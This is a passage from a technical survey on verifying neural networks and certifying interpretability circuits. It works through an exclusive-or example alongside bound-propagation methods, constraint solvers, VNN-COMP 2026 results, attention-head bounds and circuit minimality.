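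### Several explanations for one network

Even if the ablations are well chosen and nothing is hidden, more than one explanation may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or and enumerated the candidate explanations instead of searching for one.

The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit. They also started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

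Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

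Many of these circuits probably overlap, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. But choosing the sparsest still left more than one, and the two algorithms are different claims about how the network works. Even in the hand-built network, one can interpret h1 either as "x1 or x2", as above, or as the number of ones in the input, and both interpretations pass every interchange test with the threshold at ½. An explanation also doesn't have to be a circuit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that described networks that process a sentence word by word as finite-state automata.

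Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues themselves offer a pragmatic defence that if an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, an equally good rival does not make it less useful. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. The defence is weaker if someone wants to rely on an explanation for untested inputs, where rivals that have agreed so far may make different predictions.

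### Conditions on the steps in between

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both judge an explanation by the network's outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require the intermediate steps to match as well. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps, and the researcher has to supply translations in both directions, from activations to the explanation's symbols and back. Four conditions, which they call axioms, must then hold at every step:

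- **Prefix equivalence:** after both have run up to this step, the network's translated state equals the explanation's state.
- **Component equivalence:** the same holds for this step alone, starting from the network's own translated state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the explanation runs up to this step and the network finishes the job, the final answer is the same.
- **Component replaceability:** the same holds if the explanation takes over only this step.

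Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The prefix conditions are there because errors can accumulate across steps. If ten steps each fail on 5% of inputs, at least one of them could fail on as many as 50% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

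Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses such as "x0 or x1" and "x1 or not x2", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. Each formula has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments to try. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the paper, the first layer parses the clauses, and 34 hidden units in the second layer each respond to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The model, they say, answers "satisfiable" if any of these units is active. They describe the units in two ways, with decision trees or with lists of assignments that switch each unit on.

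| Part of the explanation | Internal states differ (ε) | Answer changes after replacement (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer parses clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Hidden units, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Hidden units, plain lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The plain lists describe the hidden units less accurately but preserve the answer better, so a test based only on outputs would have chosen the less accurate description. The low figures for the hidden units in the last column depend partly on how Palumbo and colleagues translated back into activations, because they amplified the active units. Without this step, the answer changed for up to 24.9% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the lists.

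Other choices in the translations also affect the results. The 0.004% in the first row corresponds to no failures on the test formulas, but only if "x0 or x1" counts as the same clause as "x1 or x0". If order matters, ε is 84.9%. Palumbo and colleagues also checked a well-known explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation had no failures when they treated internal states with the same downstream effects as equal. When they instead rounded the states to one decimal place, ε for the middle step was 1, the worst possible value.

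### Testing a specification of binary increment

For most networks, researchers have to guess the algorithm. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, took theirs from a proof. Theorists had shown that a small transformer can add 1 to a binary number by giving an explicit program for it in B-RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of idealised transformers. For each position k of the output, the program computes three values:

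B = the k-th bit of the input

C = 1 if all the bits to the right of k are 1, otherwise 0 (the carry)

Y = B exclusive-or C

For example, the successor of 1011 is 1100. At the second position, B is 0 and both bits to its right are 1, so C is 1 and Y is 1.

Lu and colleagues turned the program into a causal model with these three variables, then trained two-layer transformers of about 404,000 weights on half of the available numbers. The networks got every remaining number right at each length tested, from 8 to 24 bits. The researchers then used DAS to look for one direction per variable at four places in the network. For 16-bit numbers, interchange accuracy was 98% for B after the first attention step, 96% for C after the first feedforward step, and 97% for Y after the last, compared with 50% by chance. Each variable was in the kind of component that the program predicts.

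The controls are better than usual for work of this kind. When Lu and colleagues replaced the exclusive-or in the specification with "and" or "or", the score for Y fell to 52% and 54%. An untrained network scored about 50% throughout. On a network trained to subtract 1 instead, C and Y fell to near chance, but B still scored 97%, as it should, because subtraction needs the same bit. During training, the scores stayed low while the network was only memorising its examples, then rose above 95% in the order B, C, Y as accuracy on new numbers rose sharply.

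The evidence does not show that the network runs this program and no other. Scores of 95% to 99% mean that some swaps fail, and exact abstraction allows none. The result for Y is weaker evidence than the other two, because a direction that carries the answer at the end of the last layer is close to being the answer. The directions for B and C are learned, so the worries about DAS apply to them, although the controls show that DAS does not find a high score for every specification. None of the controls uses a rival algorithm that gets increment right by another route, such as locating the last 0 and flipping everything from there on. Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that such a rival might also pass.

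## Bounding a network's outputs with a general-purpose verifier

A general-purpose verifier does not use the evidence that interventions give about how a network works. Most verifiers try to prove the property by computing bounds on the outputs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verifiers that pass the question to a constraint solver from those that carry bounds through the network layer by layer. Some of the strongest tools now do both. Most of the methods are short enough to try by hand on the exclusive-or network over the whole unit square, where the true range of y is 0 to 1.

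### Intervals and straight lines

*Interval arithmetic* replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. As before, let s = x1 + x2, which runs from 0 to 2. Then h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 between 0 and 1. Since y = h1 − 2·h2, y lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The limits are sound but loose. The upper limit combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, but h1 is 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is not 0.

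*Linear bounds* avoid some of this by expressing each unit in terms of the inputs that it shares with other units. In the unit square s is never negative, so h1 is simply s. Only h2 needs an approximation, because s − 1 can have either sign. Researchers call such a unit *unstable*, and a unit like h1 *stable*. Two straight lines enclose h2:

a(s − 1) ≤ h2 ≤ s/2, for any slope a from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through its corner. Substituting them into y = s − 2·h2 gives:

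0 ≤ y ≤ s − 2a(s − 1)

The lower bound is already exact. The upper bound is a straight line in s, so its maximum is the larger of 2a (at s = 0) and 2 − 2a (at s = 2). This maximum is 2 when a is 0 or 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic, and 1 when a = ½, which is exact.

CROWN, a method from 2018, computes such bounds for whole networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable unit with one of its lines. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point and the bounds remain sound. Both methods are part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition this year, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).

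Other tools, such as PyRAT and CORA, use *zonotopes*, which describe a set of values by a centre and a list of error terms that several values can share. The inputs here are x1 = ½ + ½e1 and x2 = ½ + ½e2, where each e lies between −1 and 1. Two parallel lines of slope ½ enclose h2, so h2 = s/2 − ¼ + ¼e3, where e3 is a new error term. Then y = s − 2·h2 = ½ − ½e3, which lies between 0 and 1. The terms e1 and e2 cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic.

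All of these bounds depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Suppose someone replaces h1 with two units:

p = ReLU(s − 1)

q = ReLU(1 − s)

y = 1 + p − q − 2·h2

Since p − q = s − 1, the output is unchanged. But the network now has three unstable units instead of one, and linear bounds with the best possible slopes only prove that y lies between −½ and 1½. The tool Relusplitter uses the same idea to make test problems harder. Given a network and a property, it makes stable units unstable without changing what the network computes.

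### Splitting into cases

Splitting the domain by the sign of s − 1 removes the approximation and gives the same two cases as the earlier hand proof. No unit is unstable within either case, so linear bounds are exact in both. This also holds for the version with p and q.

Interval arithmetic gains less from this split. When s runs from 1 to 2, h1 still lies between 1 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so the limits on y are −1 and 2. Splitting the inputs instead works better. With the unit square divided into 400 squares of side 0.05, interval arithmetic puts y between −0.1 and 1.1. Halving the side halves the excess but needs four times as many squares. However many squares are used, this method cannot prove that y is at most 1, because some square always touches the line s = 1, where y reaches its maximum. A property that holds with some margin is much easier to prove than one that holds with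 equality at some input.

Halving the side multiplies the number of boxes by 4 with two inputs and by 32 with five, and with the 784 pixels of a digit it is hopeless. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and the signs of units on larger ReLU networks. The general procedure is *branch and bound*:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by adjusting an input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
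2. If the search fails, bound the output over the whole domain.
3. If the bounds prove the property, stop. Otherwise split the domain on an input or on the sign of an unstable unit.
4. Bound each piece, discard the pieces where the property holds, and split the rest again.

For a ReLU network, splitting on signs ends, at the latest, when each on-off pattern has its own piece. With good bounds, the verifier can discard most of these pieces in large groups. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to an extension that builds the chosen signs into the linear bounds, so the same fast calculation works on every piece and a graphics processor can handle many pieces at a time.

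### Constraint solvers and Reluplex

A *mixed-integer* solver receives the choice of case as an extra variable. For h2, let d be a switch that must be either 0 or 1, and require:

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ s − 1, h2 ≤ d, h2 ≤ s − d

The constraints force h2 to be 0 if d = 0 and s − 1 if d = 1. The solver finds that the largest y satisfying all the constraints is exactly 1.

If d may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve. Summing the last two constraints gives h2 ≤ s/2, the upper line from before. Both lower lines also apply at once, so y is at most s and at most 2 − s, and therefore at most 1. The slope a = ½ is the average of those two constraints. α,β-CROWN uses the mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. For larger ones it uses linear bounds instead of a linear program because they are faster.

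*SMT* (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers come from program verification and combine a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for arithmetic. To check whether y can exceed 1, such a solver would try h2 off and find that y = s ≤ 1, then try h2 on and find that y = 2 − s ≤ 1. Since y cannot exceed 1 in either case, it would report "unsatisfiable". One competitor, NeuralSAT, also records why each attempt failed. If it finds that two units cannot both be on, it never tries that combination again, whatever the other units do.

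Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, the 2017 program mentioned earlier, belongs to this family. Its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", after the simplex method for linear programs. Reluplex starts with a solution to the linear constraints that may violate the ReLU rule at some units. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, one per possible advisory. Each property they checked is a global rule relating inputs to outputs. Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition included 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and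 a newcomer called Vibecheck completed all of them, proving the property in 139 checks and refuting it in 47. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since all three ran on graphics processors.

### Why some questions stay hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms. A benchmark in the competition encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks with one hidden layer, and such an encoding can be written in a few lines.

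Let each input x be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" gets one unit:

ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

At whole-number inputs, this unit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs must also be kept from taking values in between. For each variable, add two units that compute:

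ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

This term rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it is zero only at the two ends. (It is the exclusive-or network's y as a function of s, rescaled.) The second output is the sum of these terms. The formula has a solution exactly when some input in the box makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a verifier that can decide whether such an input exists also determines whether the formula has a solution.

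Hardness concerns only the worst case. The benchmark has 100 networks built from formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Given about 100 seconds per network, four tools classified all 100 correctly. PyRAT found all 50 solutions but proved only 39 of the other formulas unsolvable.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, up from the 8 teams reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and its developers say they wrote it with an AI coding tool over two months.

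| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Digit and photo classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | about 30 s | 152 of 180 |
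| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved all 1,458 questions in the five main-track benchmarks that use only networks with 35,000 parameters or fewer. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, though. VGGNet-16 is 10,000 times the size of an aircraft network, but some of its questions let only a single pixel vary. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools solved 36 questions, all by finding counterexamples. On the drone controller, which has only 275 parameters, PyRAT found 8 of the 12 counterexamples but proved none of the 68 true properties.

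The shares in the table don't measure the chance of success on a typical question. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the vision-transformer and 100-class benchmarks, and left out images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. Participants also vote on which benchmarks go into the main track and may tune their tools for each one.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if neither proves the property. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN found, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. So a simple search finds most of the violations in these benchmarks, but most of the proofs need splitting or another way of tightening the bounds.

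The competition also introduced a format for writing properties in which a single property can refer to two networks. This makes it easier to specify that a circuit should agree with the network it came from.

### Products and semidefinite relaxations

Linear bounds suit ReLU networks, whose only nonlinear operation has one input and one corner. They do worse when a network multiplies or squares varying quantities, because they handle each operation separately. For example, on the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1, each square can be as large as 1, so bounding the squares separately gives an upper bound of 2 on their sum. The true maximum is 1, because the squares cannot both equal 1 at the same point.

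A *semidefinite relaxation* treats the products together. It introduces a variable Y11 for x1², Y12 for x1·x2 and Y22 for x2², and arranges them in a table:

| 1 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | Y11 | Y12 |
| **x2** | Y12 | Y22 |

Any table built from real products is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that multiplying it on both sides by the same vector never gives a negative number. The relaxation keeps this requirement but no longer requires each entry to equal its product, such as Y11 = x1². The resulting problem is convex, so solvers can handle it reliably. In the example, the disc becomes the constraint Y11 + Y22 ≤ 1, and the relaxation gives the correct bound of 1.

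ReLU units fit the same scheme, because h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0. The scheme cannot improve the bounds for the exclusive-or network, because linear bounds are already exact there. Its drawback is the size of the table, which has a row and a column for every varying quantity.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates how much separate bounds overestimate the curved part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its best straight-line approximation at the centre of the domain. Separate bounds add up the maximum of each operation, whereas the true answer is a single maximum over all the operations together. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in most transformers, computes the variance of a vector's entries. For a 768-entry vector in the smallest GPT-2, bounding the squares one at a time overestimates the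 curved part of the variance by a factor of 767. Adjusting the slopes doesn't help, because the lower limit on the overestimate is the same for every choice of slope.

### Attention heads

The competition's vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers and three heads per layer, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with something easier to verify. α,β-CROWN still proved only 62% of the properties. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this benchmark has almost no counterexamples that could expose a wrong proof.)

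Ataei shows that the softmax alone is easy to bound, despite its exponentials and division. If each score can vary freely within its own interval and the values that the head reads are fixed, one can find the worst case by sorting those values and trying each possible cut-off, with the scores of the values above it set to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits.

The score is hard to bound because it is a product of the query and the key. It is linear in the key if the query is fixed, but if both vary, it is a sum of terms such as u·v, where u is a coordinate of one token and v a coordinate of the other. Once the u's are chosen, the best v's are easy to find, since each v goes to one end of its interval depending on a sign. But choosing the u's means picking among 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n coordinates. Ataei uses this to encode the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide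 the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Finding the exact worst case for one head is therefore NP-hard even with only two tokens, each varying in a box.

Approximate answers can be just as hard to compute. When the score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always keep its error within 1/200 of the output's total range, unless P = NP. This result applies to tokens that vary in boxes. When two tokens vary in balls and their values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute, but the general case for balls remains open.

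#### An exact answer when the query is fixed

Someone who is prepared to hold the reading position fixed can have the exact worst case quickly. The head's output, read along one direction, is a weighted average of the values hⱼ at each position, with weights proportional to exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the score. This average exceeds a number λ exactly when:

Σ exp(sⱼ)·(hⱼ − λ) > 0

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximise each term separately and add the maxima. Repeating this for different values of λ gives results closer to the worst case.

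For example, suppose one position has score 0 and value 0, and the token at a second position is either A, with score 0 and value 1, or B, with score 1 and value 0.8. For λ = 0.5, the first position contributes −0.5, and the second contributes 0.5 with A or 0.82 with B. The largest sum is 0.32, so the output can exceed 0.5. For λ = 0.6, the largest sum is −0.6 + 0.54 = −0.06, so the output cannot exceed 0.6. The true maximum output is 0.585, reached with token B.

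The same method gives exact answers for any query if each token comes from a list, because it can be applied to each candidate query separately. This matters for toy models, whose inputs are usually lists of tokens. For a head that reads the maximum-of-four sequences, the method needs only 64 × 3 × 64 = 12,288 scores between the query and the other positions, rather than a run on every sequence. The problem is NP-hard when tokens can vary over continuous boxes, and the number of combinations is not the cause.

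#### When everything varies

If the query varies continuously, one can only bound the output. The simplest method bounds the attention weights and the values separately, and it fails for much the same reason as interval arithmetic does on the exclusive-or network. Suppose that a fixed token has score 0 and value 0, and a moving token has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. The moving token gets at most 52.5% of the attention (at t = 0.1), and its value is at most 1.1 (at t = −0.1), so the separate bounds give an upper limit of about 0.577 on the output. The true maximum is only 0.523, because the two extremes occur at different values of t. The overestimate of 0.055 is larger than the output's entire range, which is 0.050 wide.

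Ataei avoids this with a semidefinite relaxation that includes variables for the products of attention weights and token changes, which link where a head attends with what it reads there. An exponential cone constraint bounds the softmax's exponential exactly from below, and a chord bounds it from above. On an interval of width w, the chord exceeds the curve by at most about w²/8 times the curve's height. Halving the radius, the allowed change in the tokens, halves w and cuts this error to a quarter. The other errors shrink at the same rate, so the total error is proportional to the square of the radius. Ataei proves that this relaxation cannot achieve a better rate in general.

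The test covered all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 on five short prompts. Each token's vector could move within a ball whose radius was a small percentage of the vector's length. The table gives the median overestimate as a share of the true range of the head's output.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| fixed | 1% | 11% | 9% | 2.2% |
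| varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| varying | 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 10% |

Ataei's bound was tighter than those from interval arithmetic and CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Interval arithmetic was too loose to be useful, with overestimates of at least 570%. In these tests, CROWN's error also shrank at least as fast as the square of the radius, so the measured advantage of Ataei's bound over CROWN is a constant factor when the query is fixed and a factor that grows with the radius when the query varies. However, CROWN has no proof that its error must shrink this fast.

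The semidefinite program gives the tighter bound but is slow. It took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query and 5 tokens to attend to, and over six minutes with 13 tokens, while CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head and α-CROWN under a second. The radii are also small. Above roughly 0.4% of a token's length, the attention scores of a typical GPT-2 head can vary so much that several tokens compete for its attention, and at those radii every method gave loose bounds on artificial heads. At a radius of 2%, only 24% of the cases had a bound within 10% of the output's range.

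Each of these results bounds a single head's output along one direction, under changes to the normalised vectors that the head reads. If the scale of the final normalisation is held constant, the direction can be chosen to give the head's direct contribution to a logit difference. The bound does not cover what later layers do with the head's output, or how changes in an early token reach the head through the layers before it.

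Ataei studied one step of that longer path by bounding how much the curved part of one GPT-2 block could affect a head in the next block. At the median, the sum of separate maxima was 140 times the true value. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times that sum. Tight bounds on individual heads do not yet give a tight bound on a whole model.

### When the answer is "unknown"

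A loose bound is still true. With slope a = 0, linear bounds show that y ≤ 2 for the exclusive-or network, and trying a few inputs turns up y = 1 at (0, 1), so the maximum is at least 1 and at most 2. This proves "y is at most 2.5" and refutes "y is at most 0.9", but the verifier would report "unknown" for "y is at most 1.5", although that property is true. The upper bound and the largest output found are both worth computing, because the gap between them measures how much of the uncertainty is due to the method.

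A verifier's "unknown" result is easy to misread as evidence that a network isn't robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for two photo classifiers that Kaulen had trained to be easy to verify. The verifier proved that the smaller network classifies 66.0% of test images correctly under every small change of the allowed size, and that the wider one does so for 60.3%. The result was unknown for another 6.6% of images for the smaller network and 14.3% for the wider one, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

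A failed search for a counterexample is only weak evidence that a property holds. One of the competition's benchmarks contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard search methods. SuperSimple found none of them, while Vibecheck found 39.

The next thing to try is better slopes, which take the least computation, and then splitting. In Ataei's tests on GPT-2 heads with a radius of 1%, allowing 24 semidefinite programs per head cut the median gap between the bound and the worst input found from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. On half of those heads, a rule that estimated the effect of each possible split in advance reduced the gap to 1.3%, compared with 2.9% for a rule that split wherever the approximation was crudest.

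Simplifying the network before rerunning the verifier can also help. In the version of the exclusive-or network with p and q, the units p and h2 are identical. Merging them gives y = 1 − p − q, which makes the linear bounds exact again. Small networks often contain units that are always on or always off in the chosen domain, and removing or absorbing them doesn't affect whether the property holds.

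If the bounds are still too loose to prove the claim, one may have to narrow it. One can search for the largest radius at which the proof succeeds, hold an attention head's query fixed, or replace a continuous region with a list of tokens. Branch and bound also records the parts of the domain where it proved the property, and the guarantee holds there even if the rest remains unproven.

Retraining the network for verifiability is the most powerful remedy but the least useful for interpretability, because a proof about the retrained network doesn't apply to the network that someone wanted to understand. It can also lower accuracy. The smaller of the two photo classifiers above is 83.5% accurate on unaltered images, while a network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, is only 57.2% accurate.

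## Certifying a circuit inside a network

A verifier can check claims about both a whole network and a circuit inside it. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's everywhere in a region around some sample inputs. They define two such properties because a circuit's output depends on both the input and the values that replace the components outside the circuit.

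### Changing the input and changing the patch

Let f_G(x) be the network's output on input x, and f_C(x | α) the output of circuit C when the components outside it are held at the values α. A circuit is *input-robust* on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if for one fixed choice of α:

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Z is typically a few small boxes, one around each sample input. A circuit is *patching-robust* at a sample input x if:

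|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α in H(Z)

Here the input is fixed and the patch varies. H(Z) contains the values that the outside components take when the full network runs on inputs in Z. All the values in one patch come from the same input, so the network can produce them together.

One circuit in the exclusive-or network, y = h1 − 2·h2, keeps h1 and sets h2 to 0. At (0.45, 0.45), h2 is already 0, so the circuit and the network both output 0.9. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the sum of the inputs can reach 1.1, where h2 is 0.1, the network outputs 0.9 and the circuit outputs 1.1. The smallest tolerance for which the circuit is input-robust on this box is therefore 0.2, even though its output matches the network's at the sample point.

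For patching-robustness, we hold the input at (0.45, 0.45) and let h2 take any value it can reach on the unit square, from 0 to 1. The circuit's output then ranges from 0.9 down to −1.1, a gap of 2. If the patches come only from the small box, the gap is 0.2 again. Because the gap depends so heavily on the size of the patching region, a patching certificate that doesn't state it is close to meaningless.

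Patching-robustness can catch a mistake that input-robustness misses. The earlier version of this network with a backup unit computes y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3, where h3 is always 0 unless someone ablates h2. The circuit {h1, h3}, with h2 set to 0, matches the network exactly on the whole square, so it is input-robust with a tolerance of 0. But it includes h3, which the intact network never uses, and omits h2, which the network does use. Patching h2 to 1 at the input (0, 1) makes this circuit output −1 instead of 1. Patching h3 doesn't change the output of the circuit {h1, h2}, because h3 is always 0 in the intact network.

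### Two networks in one query

Both properties compare two networks, so Hadad and colleagues combine the two into one for the verifier. Their *siamese encoding* places a copy of the circuit beside the full network. For input-robustness the two halves share their input. In the example this gives:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y′ = ReLU(x1 + x2)

input condition: 0.35 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.55 and 0.35 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.55

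unsafe output: y′ − y > δ or y′ − y < −δ

The verifier has to account for how the outputs of the two halves, y and y′, vary together. Interval arithmetic bounds them separately, with y between 0.5 and 1.1 and y′ between 0.7 and 1.1, so it can only show that y′ − y lies between −0.4 and 0.6. Linear bounds are tighter because both copies of h1 equal x1 + x2 in this box and cancel. This leaves 2·h2, whose bounds are exactly 0 and 0.2.

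For patching-robustness the halves have separate inputs. The full network reads z, which varies over the region, and passes the activations of the outside components across to the circuit, which reads the fixed input x:

y′ = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1)

The verifier compares y′ with the network's output on x, which is constant. Hadad and colleagues join three branches to certify both properties together. The first supplies the patches, the second runs the full network on the varying input, and the third runs the circuit on that input with the patches inserted. Each extra branch adds units that the verifier must bound.

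### Searching for a small circuit

The whole network is trivially a faithful circuit, so only small circuits are useful. The search for one works like the search for sufficient input features, but over components. It moves from the network's output back towards its input, removing each component that the verifier proves unnecessary.

A single pass needs one query per component. This was enough to find a subset-minimal set of input features, but it isn't always enough for circuits. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with units ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x, whose output is the first minus the second plus the third. On inputs from 0 to 1, the output is x. Removing any one unit changes the output, so the search stops with all three, even though removing both ReLU units together would leave it unchanged.

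They therefore distinguish four kinds of minimality, and illustrate them with a Boolean network whose output is the exclusive-or of six components:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 exclusive-or x2

v6 = x2 exclusive-or x2 = 0

The duplicates cancel, and the output is x2. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x2 on all four inputs.

| Minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | {v1, v6} |
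| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

(For the quasi-minimal row, Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. That circuit is locally minimal as well, since removing any one of the five changes the output, so it doesn't separate the two ideas. The pair {v1, v6} does.)

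Weaker kinds of minimality take fewer queries. A binary search over a fixed ordering of the components finds a quasi-minimal circuit in logarithmically many queries, about six for 34 components. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires repeated passes until one removes nothing, which can take quadratically many queries. Neither method guarantees a subset-minimal circuit.

### When one pass is enough

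One pass does guarantee subset-minimality if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search returned a circuit that contains a smaller faithful circuit, and let c be a component that only the larger one contains. When the search tested c, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit without c was therefore faithful, so the search would have removed c, which contradicts c being in the returned circuit.

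Faithfulness is not monotonic in the Boolean network, since {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} isn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit must pass both robustness tests simultaneously, the patching region includes the input region, and the set of reachable activations is "closed under concatenation". This last condition means that if one input produces some values in one group of components, and another input produces some values in another group, then a single input can produce both.

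That assumption is very demanding. In the exclusive-or network, on the box that extends 0.1 either side of (0.5, 0.5), h1 can be 0.8 and h2 can be 0.2, but never for the same input, because h2 is 0.2 only when h1 is 1.2. The same problem arises in any network with more than one layer of components, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. Activations from the two layers can be combined freely only if the later layer is constant over the whole region, in which case there is little to explain.

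The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so monotonicity could survive without it. In this example it doesn't. Let inputs and patches both range over the box, with a tolerance of 0.3:

| Components kept | Largest gap | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | yes |
| h1 | 0.4 | no |
| h2 | 0.4 | no |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | yes |

The empty circuit keeps neither unit, so both take their values from the same other input. Its output is therefore one that the network produces somewhere in the box, where all the network's outputs lie between 0.8 and 1. Keeping only one unit mixes activations from two inputs and makes the match worse. The search starts with both units, cannot remove either, and returns the whole network, although the empty circuit passes.

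Monotonicity returns if every outside component can vary independently over the range that interval arithmetic gives it, because any value a component takes inside a larger circuit is then also a value that the test could have patched in. In the example, this raises the gap for the empty circuit to 0.6, so that circuit also fails the test. But a test that allows impossible combinations of activations is harder to pass and will tend to produce larger circuits.

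### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If the property is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set, called a *minimum hitting set*, is then a cardinally minimal circuit.

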